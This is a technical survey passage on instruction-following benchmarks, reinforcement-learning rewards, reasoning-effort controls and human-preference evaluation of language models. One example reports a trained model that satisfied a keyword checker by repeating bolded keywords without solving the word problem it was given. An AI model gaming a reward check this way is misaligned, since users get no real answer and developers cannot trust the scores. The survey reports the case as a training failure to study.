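Even at a 40.1% success rate per constraint, a model would satisfy two constraints together only 16% of the time, and three only 6%, if successes were independent. Successes evidently cluster, as expected when some models are better than others and some constraints are easier. Multiplying average rates can underestimate how often a model satisfies every constraint, so developers should measure the prompt-level score directly.

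Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on these tasks, at 48.4%. On a second set, built from AdvancedIF prompts and graded by AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 76.5%. That lead is less convincing because Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and was one of the three judges, and Xu and colleagues kept only the tasks it could solve. They also ran most open models with reasoning off and the closed ones with it on in the main comparison. Newer models have since taken the lead on both sets.

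Conversation length made no detectable difference. The models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the latest one, which suggests that the difficulty is mainly in satisfying several constraints at once rather than remembering them. The design may hide some forgetting, though. Another model had written the earlier assistant turns, and each tested model wrote only the final reply, so it could not gradually drift away from an instruction. Xu and colleagues also cite SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations.

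Scores also depend on which AI judge grades the responses. When Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses, a model's score varied by an average of 7.1 points between judges, although all three ranked the models almost identically. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of the individual criteria, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance because about 90% of criteria passed. A measure that corrects for this (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.53 and 0.64. The one-point difference between MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 on AdvancedIF is therefore too small to be meaningful.

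### Turning instructions into rewards

Microsoft AI's recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 starts with a taxonomy that groups constraints by how a grader can check them. Objective constraints include the number of sentences or items, data formats, required and forbidden words, the language of the reply, and the order of steps. Subjective ones include tone, persona, and when to ask a clarifying question. A separate list covers the demands of long conversations, such as returning to an earlier version of a text or following several instructions at once. The company can use the taxonomy to find gaps in training data, including rare combinations of constraints, and to break down the model's failures by type.

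A language model then writes instructions from the taxonomy, builds scenarios around them, each with a rubric, and critiques and rewrites its drafts. The scenarios span several languages and more than 40 subject areas, and some contain deliberate conflicts between system, developer and user instructions. Human experts contribute more complex prompts, which the company found useful for first teaching the skill, while the synthetic prompts provide coverage. Filters remove ambiguous rubrics, and the company keeps only examples that are hard for its model but that it can sometimes solve.

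In a hypothetical case, a travel company's system prompt requires replies in French, and the user asks for an encouraging answer in exactly three sentences, in English. Rule-based programs can count the sentences and detect the language, while an AI judge gives a yes or no on whether the reply is encouraging. Microsoft AI gives the judge one criterion at a time and averages several passes, so a criterion the judge accepts in three of four passes would count for 0.75. A reward model also rates the response's general quality, but this rating matters only when all the rollouts in a group tie on instruction following.

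The conflict over language needs no special mechanism here, as long as the rubric says that the reply must be in French. But the ranking a model learns depends on the quality of the rubrics. If the language model that wrote a rubric resolved the conflict in the user's favor, training would teach the wrong ranking.

Other experiments support mixing the two kinds of check. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model with code checks for some constraints and an AI judge for the rest. The model scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. Without the code checks, the IFEval score fell to 76.2% and the CFBench score barely changed. Without the judge, the scores were 74.7% and 59.0%. The judge was thus important even on IFEval, where code can check every constraint.

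The judge can also be unreliable. *AdvancedIF* trained a verifier to apply rubrics and then used it as the reward. Surge AI, a data company that helped make the benchmark, reports that the verifier's agreement with people, measured by F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.728 out of 1. That was 41% better than prompting a language model. Training with this reward raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points. A model can evidently still learn from an imperfect judge, although Surge AI sells data for this kind of training and has an interest in the result.

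### Learning the list of constraints

Developers may be tempted to train on a benchmark's constraints when the list is public. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the report on Nemotron-4, an older Nvidia model, which describes building training data from IFEval's constraint types. They attribute the low IFBench scores of models that did well on IFEval to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint rather than the general skill of following constraints.

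One of their experiments shows this. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad responses. Both methods used the same prompts and checking programs. GRPO scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval, which uses the familiar list of constraints (89.7% against 79.7%), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

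Broader training data helps. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more types of constraint for training, separate from those in IFBench, and put up to five or six constraints in each prompt. Their best run from the same model raised IFBench from 25.5% to 44.6% and IFEval from 81.1% to 92.2%. Scores still improved when training prompts had more constraints than either test uses. The range of values also mattered, as a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than one trained on a range that covered both.

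Models can also become familiar with IFBench's constraints through training. Microsoft AI's rule-based checks draw on the open-source checkers for both IFEval and IFBench, and MAI-Thinking-1 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 19 points on IFBench while trailing it slightly on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. Either training on similar constraints or a real advantage in exact formatting would produce this pattern, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A buyer should give the IFBench lead less weight than its size suggests and test the model on constraints from their own work. *LIFT* identifies one kind of constraint that IFEval lacks, which applies to only part of a response, such as a requirement for bullet points in one section of a report.

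Training on constraints can also make a model neglect the request itself. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt posed a word problem about the best price for flowers and required certain keywords and a minimum length. The model repeated the keywords in bold without solving the problem. A program that checked only for keywords would reward this response. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, the best run's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

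To remedy this, they added a reward model. A response that met its constraints gained an extra point if the reward model rated it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This restored the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6, but the IFBench score was about 30%, so most of the gain in instruction following was lost. Microsoft AI instead uses quality only to break ties. This protects the constraints better, but within a group the quality rating has no effect on a response that wins on constraints alone.

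### Does reasoning make models less obedient?

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, argued that training models to reason makes them worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds constraints to mathematics problems ranging from primary-school exercises to AIME. Of its 420 prompts, a third have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. A program checks all 15 types of constraint, which concern length, language and keywords, format, and fixed openings or endings. One type requires the model to end its response with the exact phrase "Any other questions?".

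The evaluation covered 23 open reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of prompts, and the worst did so on 7.6%. Model size did not reliably predict performance. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 41.4%, below Qwen3-4B's 44.1%. Adding constraints to the prompt also lowered mathematical accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 71.2% to 54.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

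These comparisons do not show that reasoning training caused the failures to follow instructions, because the models differ in many other ways. Fu and colleagues therefore trained four small models on mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B gave the clearest result.

| Training | All constraints met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
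| The same SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL only, with a small bonus for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other three models give much weaker support. They started at about 10%, and no form of training changed a model's score by more than nine of the 420 prompts, which could easily be chance.

Fu and colleagues ran three further experiments on the length of the chain of thought. When they sorted responses by length, those with longer reasoning broke more constraints. Problem difficulty could explain this, since hard problems lead to longer reasoning and the models also followed fewer constraints on them. They then forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, and compliance fell as they did this more often. This avoids confounding length with difficulty, but it is an artificial way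 to lengthen reasoning. They also continued RL on the same model with different length limits. When the limit rose from about 1,000 tokens to 8,000, the share of prompts on which the model met all constraints fell from 19.1% to 14.3%, while its average mathematics score rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. These changes fit their argument, but the fall in compliance amounts to only 20 prompts.

They suggest that longer reasoning weakens the instruction's influence by putting more text between it and the final answer. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, while the share of constraints met rose by less than a percentage point. Fu and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between reasoning and instruction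 following.

However, their training rewarded correct mathematics and never rewarded meeting a constraint. Instruction following can decline under such training simply because it goes unrewarded, even if it doesn't conflict with reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* is a better test of whether the two can improve together. Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, ran RL in stages, first on human preference, then on instruction following, and after that on mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. After the final stage, their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 41.7% on IFBench, 17.4 points more than before RL. Its score also rose by 2.2 points to 83.3% on AIME 2025, and by 11.5 points to 74.6% on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems.

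Wang and colleagues report a higher IFEval score for the smaller 8-billion-parameter model than for the larger model, 90.2% against 81.9%. The larger model always reasons, but the smaller one can answer with or without reasoning, and the paper reports whichever mode did better. The comparison therefore leaves open whether reasoning still lowers scores on simple constraints.

Senthil Kumar addressed that question by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the strict prompt-level score of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the score of three of four Hunyuan models, from Tencent, by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left the fourth unchanged. Between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse, but these changes largely cancelled out in the averages. Reasoning helped with planning constraints, which require counting or planning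 across the whole response, and hurt performance on precision constraints, which a single stray word or punctuation mark can break. The Qwen3 models gained an average of 5.3 points on the planning group and lost an average of 8.5 on the precision group. The loss shrank to about two points among responses of similar length, so much of it came from changes in the length of the final answer. Senthil Kumar defined the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

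Reasoning has a larger, positive effect on harder tests. In ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. *CIFE* (2025), which tests constraints on program code, also found that reasoning models did better than comparable non-reasoning models. When a response must satisfy several demands at once, the model benefits from being able to plan and check it, though reasoning used at least seven times as many tokens in the Qwen3.5 models.

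The trade-off no longer holds in general. Training that rewards only correct answers can weaken instruction following, but a developer can avoid most of the loss by also rewarding instruction following, and recent models usually follow difficult combinations of constraints better when they reason. Two narrower problems remain. Reasoning can still cause slips in exact wording and punctuation, and added instructions can still make a model worse at the task itself, an effect that *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found in several models. A test that scores only the constraints will miss the second problem, so MathIF's most useful feature may be that it scores the constraints and the answer together.

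## Controlling how much a model reasons

Reasoning tokens take time and money whether or not they improve the answer. Someone checking a date wants a reply within a second, while someone stuck on a proof may be willing to wait ten minutes, so many developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. This differs from limiting the length of the answer, an instruction that a model can follow after any amount of reasoning. It also differs from a model's ability to control the content of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* explains that developers read the chain of thought for oversight, so they do not want models to have this ability.

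### The controls users get

The simplest control is a switch that turns reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the model skips the separate chain of thought and starts on its answer, though it may still show some working there. Named effort levels such as "low" and "high" give more choice but don't specify a number of tokens. A token budget sets a limit, and either software cuts the reasoning off at that limit or the model has learned to finish within it. A model can also set its own level, without the user choosing one, by using more tokens on problems that are hard for it.

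DeepSeek lets V4 users turn reasoning off or choose between two levels of it. Non-think mode answers directly, High reasons first, and Max reasons for longer, prompted by an added system instruction to be extremely thorough. On knowledge and reasoning tests, the company gave the three modes context windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens, respectively. These are upper limits, so they don't show how many tokens the model used.

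| Test | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| HLE, without tools | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| MCPAtlas (work with many tools) | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

Switching reasoning on triples V4-Pro's HMMT score, and moving from High to Max adds about one more point. On Apex, which is harder, moving from High to Max adds eleven points. Software repair scores depend much less on the mode, perhaps because an agent that can run code learns from the output what it would otherwise have to work out by reasoning. The gaps in mathematics may also partly reflect the 8K limit, which could have cut off some Non-think attempts, and V4-Pro's Max prompt, which also asked for a proof.

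More reasoning effort can also make up for a smaller model. V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, but Flash in Max mode scores 33.0% on Apex, above Pro's 27.4% in High. Flash still scores lower on the factual questions, with 34.1% against Pro's 46.2%, since reasoning cannot easily supply a fact the model never learned. A comparison between two models is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting of each.

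Among closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at a named effort level, such as medium, high or xhigh, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tool can also cap the reasoning tokens in each request. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used that cap with the slightly older Claude Opus 5, but it had no visible effect, for reasons explained below.

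### Training a model to reason more or less

The obvious way to discourage waste is to charge for tokens. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, write the goal as

$$J = E[R - \lambda T]$$

where R is the reward for the task, T is the number of tokens and λ is the price of one token. A fixed price causes trouble in training. A problem that needs 20,000 tokens pays ten times as much as one that needs 2,000, even if neither solution contains a wasted word, so the model learns to skimp on hard problems.

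Microsoft AI avoids this by making the price depend on how often the model solves the problem. For MAI-Thinking-1 it subtracted from each rollout's reward

$$0.25 \times \text{pass rate} \times \frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

Suppose the limit is 64K tokens and an answer takes 16K, a quarter of the limit. If the model solves the problem 80% of the time, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.006. The company trains on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%, so the penalty never exceeds 0.2, and a correct answer that fills the limit still scores higher than a wrong one, other things being equal. The penalty's main effect is to favor the shorter of two correct answers.

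The penalty also shrinks during training. Microsoft AI began with a limit of 8K tokens and doubled it in stages to 128K. The same 16K-token answer to the easier problem would have received a penalty of 0.2 under the 16K limit and 0.1 under the 32K limit. The company removed the penalty at 128K. This formula trains a model to be brief on easy problems, but users can't adjust the model's effort, because the prompt never mentions it.

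Kleinman and colleagues put the effort setting into the prompt, with a sentence such as "Let's spend 40% effort." The model then makes 16 attempts, and the training code averages the length of the correct ones. An attempt earns the reward only if it is correct and shorter than

$$r \times 2.5 \times \text{average length of correct attempts}$$

where r is the requested effort, from 0.2 to 1. If correct attempts average 4,000 tokens, a request for 100% effort allows 10,000 tokens, 40% allows 4,000 and 20% allows 2,000. On a harder problem that averages 12,000 tokens, 20% allows 6,000. The user can therefore ask for little effort without knowing how long the problem ought to take. The average comes from attempts at the same effort setting, so the limit tightens as the model's answers get shorter.

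On mathematics, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters matched their original accuracy with reasoning 1.9 to 3.7 times shorter. Reasoning shrank the most for the smaller models. All four had learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so much of their reasoning was probably unnecessary, and a newer model's might shrink less. At full effort, a 1.5-billion-parameter version used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

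*ORBIT*, by contrast, uses fixed limits. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, trained Qwen3-4B with a window of 32K tokens, then 16K, 8K and 4K, and kept a copy of the model from each stage. An attempt that overran the window earned nothing, so the expected reward on a problem was

$$P(\text{finishes in time}) \times P(\text{correct, if it finishes})$$

and the model could raise it by finishing more often or by reasoning better within the limit. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate whichever copy matched the mode named in the prompt: Low, Mid, High or Xhigh. When they tried to train all four modes together with RL instead, Mid, High and Xhigh became almost identical. This may be why DeepSeek also trains a separate specialist for each mode before combining them.

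A model can set its own reasoning effort instead of taking it from the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, trained models to predict, before reasoning, their chance of success and the budget they would need. The models could also give up on a problem, which earned a small reward if all 16 attempts at it failed and a larger penalty if any succeeded. Across seven benchmarks and three starting models, this training cut reasoning tokens by 54% and raised accuracy by up to 3.2%. On problems that the original 4-billion-parameter model had failed on all 16 attempts, token use fell by 92%.

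A model that solves a problem 5% of the time still fails 16 times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, so 16 failures do not prove that the model cannot solve the problem. When all 16 attempts fail, the training rewards the model for giving up, which suits a user who will make one attempt better than one who would make a hundred.

### Measuring whether the control works

One test is whether the model follows the setting. A cap enforced by software always holds, but it may cut the model off before it has answered. When the model has to keep to a budget itself, testers compare the tokens requested with the tokens used. Kleinman and colleagues used 45 problems to match the effort setting to a share of full-effort length. On new problems, the share the model used differed from the share requested by 11% on average. A setting of "50% effort" therefore reliably gives about half the full-effort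 reasoning, but a user still cannot predict the bill for a problem of unknown difficulty. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found that models largely ignore a budget stated in the prompt unless they are trained to follow it.

A model can follow the setting and still answer inaccurately, so testers also plot accuracy against the average number of tokens, with one point for each setting. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a point to such curves without any training. They found that Qwen3-8B's switch depends on very little text. The word "Okay" at the start triggers long reasoning, and a line break after an empty reasoning section suppresses it. Putting both cues in the prompt produced an intermediate amount of reasoning. The results below are for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

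| Mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 87.2% | 898 | about 1,030 |
| Mid-Think | 92.0% | 3,007 | about 3,270 |
| Reasoning on | 94.0% | 5,099 | about 5,420 |

The last column divides tokens by accuracy, which is the simplest version of cost per solved task. This measure always favors switching reasoning off, because most of these problems are easy enough to solve without it. The number of tokens used for each additional solution is a more useful measure. For every 100 problems, Mid-Think uses about 211,000 more tokens than no reasoning and solves 4.8 more, or roughly 44,000 tokens per extra solution. Full reasoning uses another 209,000 tokens and solves two more, or about 105,000 per extra solution. Whether the extra solutions justify the tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user.

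An easy test also makes reasoning look less valuable than it is. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 83.2% to 94.6% on MATH500, but from 21.3% to 71.6% on AIME problems. A developer can therefore make a low-effort mode look nearly as good as a high-effort one by choosing easy problems.

More reasoning effort usually raises scores, but not on every test. *ORBIT*'s version of Qwen3-4B improved at each step on AIME 2025, from 46.8% with 3,800 tokens in Low to 78.2% with 17,400 in Xhigh. Its version of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model changed little on GPQA, scoring 31.5%, 32.3%, 31.9% and 34.8% in the four modes, although its reasoning nearly tripled in length. V4-Pro's MCPAtlas score fell by 0.6 points from High to Max. Drops this small could easily be chance, but users paying for the highest setting still have reason to check that it improves results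 on their own work.

Token counts are also a poor measure of cost. In the robotics study, DeepSeek V4 wrote 6.0 million output tokens and cost $33, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 3.6 million and cost $417, mainly because its price per token was far higher. Fable's programs succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44% for DeepSeek's. For every model tested, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by more than twenty to one, because an agent rereads its growing record of the session at each step. Halving an agent's reasoning may therefore reduce its cost by much less than half.

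### A budget that never took effect

Chen and colleagues had coding agents write programs to control simulated robot arms, then revise the programs over two rounds of feedback. They ran Claude Opus 5 with a budget of 32K reasoning tokens per request ("high") and with 4K ("low"). After two rounds, the "high" programs succeeded 81% of the time and the "low" ones 74%, which looks like a modest benefit from extra reasoning.

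The token counts rule that explanation out. For the initial programs, the median session used 17,800 reasoning tokens under the larger budget and 18,600 under the smaller one. Sessions had about 40 turns, and the median turn used 420 tokens under one budget and 387 under the other, so requests rarely came near either cap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs under the two budgets were repeated samples of one model rather than a test of effort, and the seven-point gap gives some idea of how much results can vary by chance.

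The cap should have applied to the whole session. A session limit of 4K tokens would have changed the agent's behavior considerably, since the typical session used more than four times that. The team also let each machine's settings determine Claude Code's named effort level, and not every machine recorded it. Anyone who reports results by effort setting should publish the number of tokens used at each one, because the label alone is not evidence that the setting had any effect.

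### What a training budget costs at other budgets

Developers have to cap rollout length in RL because long rollouts take a lot of compute, and they often set the cap below the length the model would otherwise use. To test how this affects the finished model, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics, gave no reward to rollouts that reached the cap without an answer, and then evaluated the models with much larger token budgets. The table gives AIME results for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a cap of 8K tokens.

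| Budget at test time | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only at 8K tokens would report a gain of 41 points and miss that the model scores 22 points below the original at 64K. With a training cap of 4K, the gain was 34.8 points at 4K and the loss was 30.2 points at 64K, averaged over three runs. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, across the three models. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the model keeps behaving as if the cap were there. Given 64K tokens, the original model used 27,300 on average, while the model trained at 4K used about 5,000.

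Part of the gain at small budgets came from finishing within the limit. At 8K tokens, the original model ran out in 95% of its AIME attempts. When the researchers stopped it at 4K and made it answer, its GPQA score rose by 56.2 points, so it had often reached the answer and kept reasoning. On AIME, this added only 8.9 points, which suggests that RL had taught the model to solve those problems in fewer steps. The loss at large budgets was harder to undo. Adding the word "Wait" to make the model trained at 4K keep reasoning did not raise its AIME score at 64K.

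The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The figures are differences from the original model's AIME score, in percentage points.

| Training with an 8K cap | Tested at 8K | Tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Rollouts that hit the cap left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty just below the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answer when a rollout hits the cap | −2.2 | −1.6 |
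| Stronger pull towards the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K, school arithmetic) | +11.6 | −6.8 |

Each row is a single run on 60 problems, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance. But the results are clear enough to show that the changes that preserved accuracy at 64K lost much of the gain at 8K.

The effect also occurs outside RL. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. When the solutions had ended naturally within 4K tokens, the score at 64K rose by 4.3 points. When the researchers had cut the solutions off at 4K and completed them with a forced answer, the score fell by 38.4 points. The damage seems to come from teaching a model to stop in the middle of its reasoning, whatever the training method.

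Training a model to reason more briefly sometimes shortens its responses substantially with little loss of accuracy. At 64K, the model trained with an 8K cap scored only 2.2 points below the original on GPQA and 1.0 point below on LiveCodeBench. Its average response fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. Many users would accept that loss of accuracy on science questions and contest programs in return for shorter responses. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend that developers report accuracy and length at several budgets, so that buyers can compare the loss in accuracy with the reduction in length.

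The experiments used models with four to five billion active parameters, and none let the cap grow during training, whereas Microsoft AI did. A growing cap might let a model relearn long reasoning, but these experiments didn't test this. *ORBIT* provides more direct evidence that a developer can avoid the loss. It shortens reasoning in much the same way, by withholding reward from attempts that exceed the cap, but it keeps the copy trained at 32K as the teacher for its highest mode. In that mode, the combined Qwen3-4B scored 78.2% on AIME 2025, against 77.1% for the original, while its Low mode used about a fifth as many tokens.

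## Measuring human preference

A request for a condolence letter or a weekend itinerary has no correct answer, but some responses are better than others. Preference alignment, in the narrow sense, means producing the response that would be rated higher, either by people or according to a written guide. People can prefer a response that is false or unsafe, so developers test factual accuracy and safety separately.

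### From comparisons to a reward

Most people struggle to mark essays consistently out of ten but can say which of two they like better. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The usual link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports players. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

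$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so less probable choices change the model more.

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt is meaningful. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so scoring a poem 3 and a recipe 2 does not show that the poem is the better response. This is not a problem for GRPO, which compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt.

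The scores also depend on the quality of the comparisons. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five public datasets of preference pairs with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model may be wrong about many of the other pairs. But when the researchers selected pairs with clear prompts and consistent scores, the resulting dataset trained better models than the best of the five while being 30% smaller, so some of the recorded choices were probably noise.

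Microsoft AI's reward model for MAI-Thinking-1 takes several responses to the same prompt together and writes a score from 1 to 5 for each, in order. Scoring them together makes the scores more comparable, but those after the first are noisier. The company therefore runs the model once per response, rotating the list so that each response comes first once, and keeps only the first score from each run. For three responses, the orders are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2.

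The reward is the probability that the model assigns to a score of 5. A response with a 40% chance of a 5 and a 60% chance of a 4 earns 0.4, while a response certain to score a 4 earns nothing, as does one certain to score a 1. The reward therefore separates excellent responses from good ones but does little to separate mediocre ones from bad ones. The company found this reward more stable in training than the alternatives it tried.

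For V4, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models and had the model grade its own responses instead. DeepSeek says this requires few human annotations, but V4 is likely to miss the same flaws when grading that it missed when writing.

### Style guides as targets

A developer can also write a description of good responses and train the model to match it. Microsoft AI's style guide calls for a professional tone unless the user asks for something playful, little preamble, and no flattering introductions. It reserves bullet points and tables for presenting several points or data, and allows emojis only in clearly casual contexts and never for list headings. AI judges grade each response 0 for major style problems, 1 for minor ones, or 2 for none. The company found that this coarse scale worked better than finer scales or a separate rubric for each prompt, and was harder for the model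 to exploit.

AI judges with rubrics also tended to make responses longer and more heavily styled. To counter this, the company works out a range of acceptable lengths for each prompt and penalizes responses outside it. It uses a range because a penalty on length alone could have taught the model to give terse answers.

A guide records what the developer thinks users should get, which may differ from what users vote for. Microsoft AI trains style partly on conversations from a public voting site, so both the developer's views and users' votes influence its model.

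### A side-by-side test, step by step

A developer can measure which model's responses people prefer by showing raters two responses to the same prompt without naming the models. Microsoft AI compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 this way on 1,276 tasks. All were in English, and 30% were multi-turn conversations. Experts wrote some of the prompts, and others came from logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The tasks included open questions, drafting, personal support and role-play, but the company left out adversarial prompts and any that needed tools or a coding environment.

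Surge AI managed the raters, who were native English speakers and had passed tests of skills such as fact-checking and reading comprehension. A rater first examined each response separately, using a search engine to check facts, and marked its issues on each of five dimensions as none, minor or major. The rater then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale, from −1.5 for "much worse" to 1.5 for "much better". This order probably makes raters less likely to choose a response on appearance alone.

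| MAI-Thinking-1 compared with | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won / tied / lost | 49% / 6% / 45% | 43% / 5% / 52% |
| Overall preference | +0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Conciseness and relevance | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Style and tone | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Completeness | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Instruction following | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Factuality | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The figures for the five separate dimensions are on a scale from −1 to 1, and each has a margin of ±0.02.

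Counting each tie as half a win gives MAI-Thinking-1 a win rate of 49% + 3% = 52% against Sonnet 4.6. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess and is a rescaled version of Bradley–Terry scores, the lead is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

If each task gives one independent rating, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49 + 0.25\times 0.06 - 0.52^2}{1276}} \approx 0.027$$

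or just under three percentage points. The true win rate could therefore lie anywhere from about 49% to 55%, and the true gap from −5 to +32 Elo points. The two models may well be equally popular.

The seven-point scale gives a slightly different result, because 0.07 ± 0.06 just excludes zero. The 0.06 is probably a 95% margin, since a single standard error could not exceed about 0.04 with this many independent ratings on this scale. The scale also records how strongly raters felt, and they seem to have felt slightly more strongly when they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 than when they preferred its rival. The evidence is thus borderline. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says users "preferred" the model to Sonnet 4.6, while another Microsoft page reports "parity", which is the safer description.

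MAI-Thinking-1 lost more clearly to Opus 4.6, with a win rate of 45.5%. It still did better on conciseness and style, which its style guide targets. Its deficits in instruction following and factuality were smaller than those leads, but these raters apparently gave them more weight rather than simply choosing the better-looking response.

Developers can also make a result look stronger by counting ties as successes. DeepSeek had annotators compare V4-Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese professional tasks, again without knowing which model was which, and reported a "non-loss rate" of 63%, which counts each tie as a full success. Two equally good models that tied 26% of the time would both score 63%. By the same measure, MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 both score above 50% against each other, at 55% and 51% respectively. With only 30 tasks, DeepSeek's figure also has a margin of error of about 17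 points either way.

### Voting arenas

An arena collects votes from anyone who visits. On the best-known one, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a single score. Two language models can be ranked even if no visitor has compared them directly, because the formula assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

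On November 22, 2026, the board that Arena (2026) keeps for everyday chat covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. A 25-point lead predicts a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-25/400}} \approx 0.54$$

so a visitor comparing the first and eighth models would prefer the eighth almost half the time. Many differences in rank are also too small to measure. In September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, the top two models had 1,507 ± 5 and 1,505 ± 4 points.

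Fable 5.2 is also one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. Everyday prompts may do little to reveal stronger reasoning. Arena now runs separate boards for search, web development and agents (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026), and a buyer should look at the one closest to the intended use.

Voters may also reward length and formatting for their own sake. Analysts can adjust for this by adding a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

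$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

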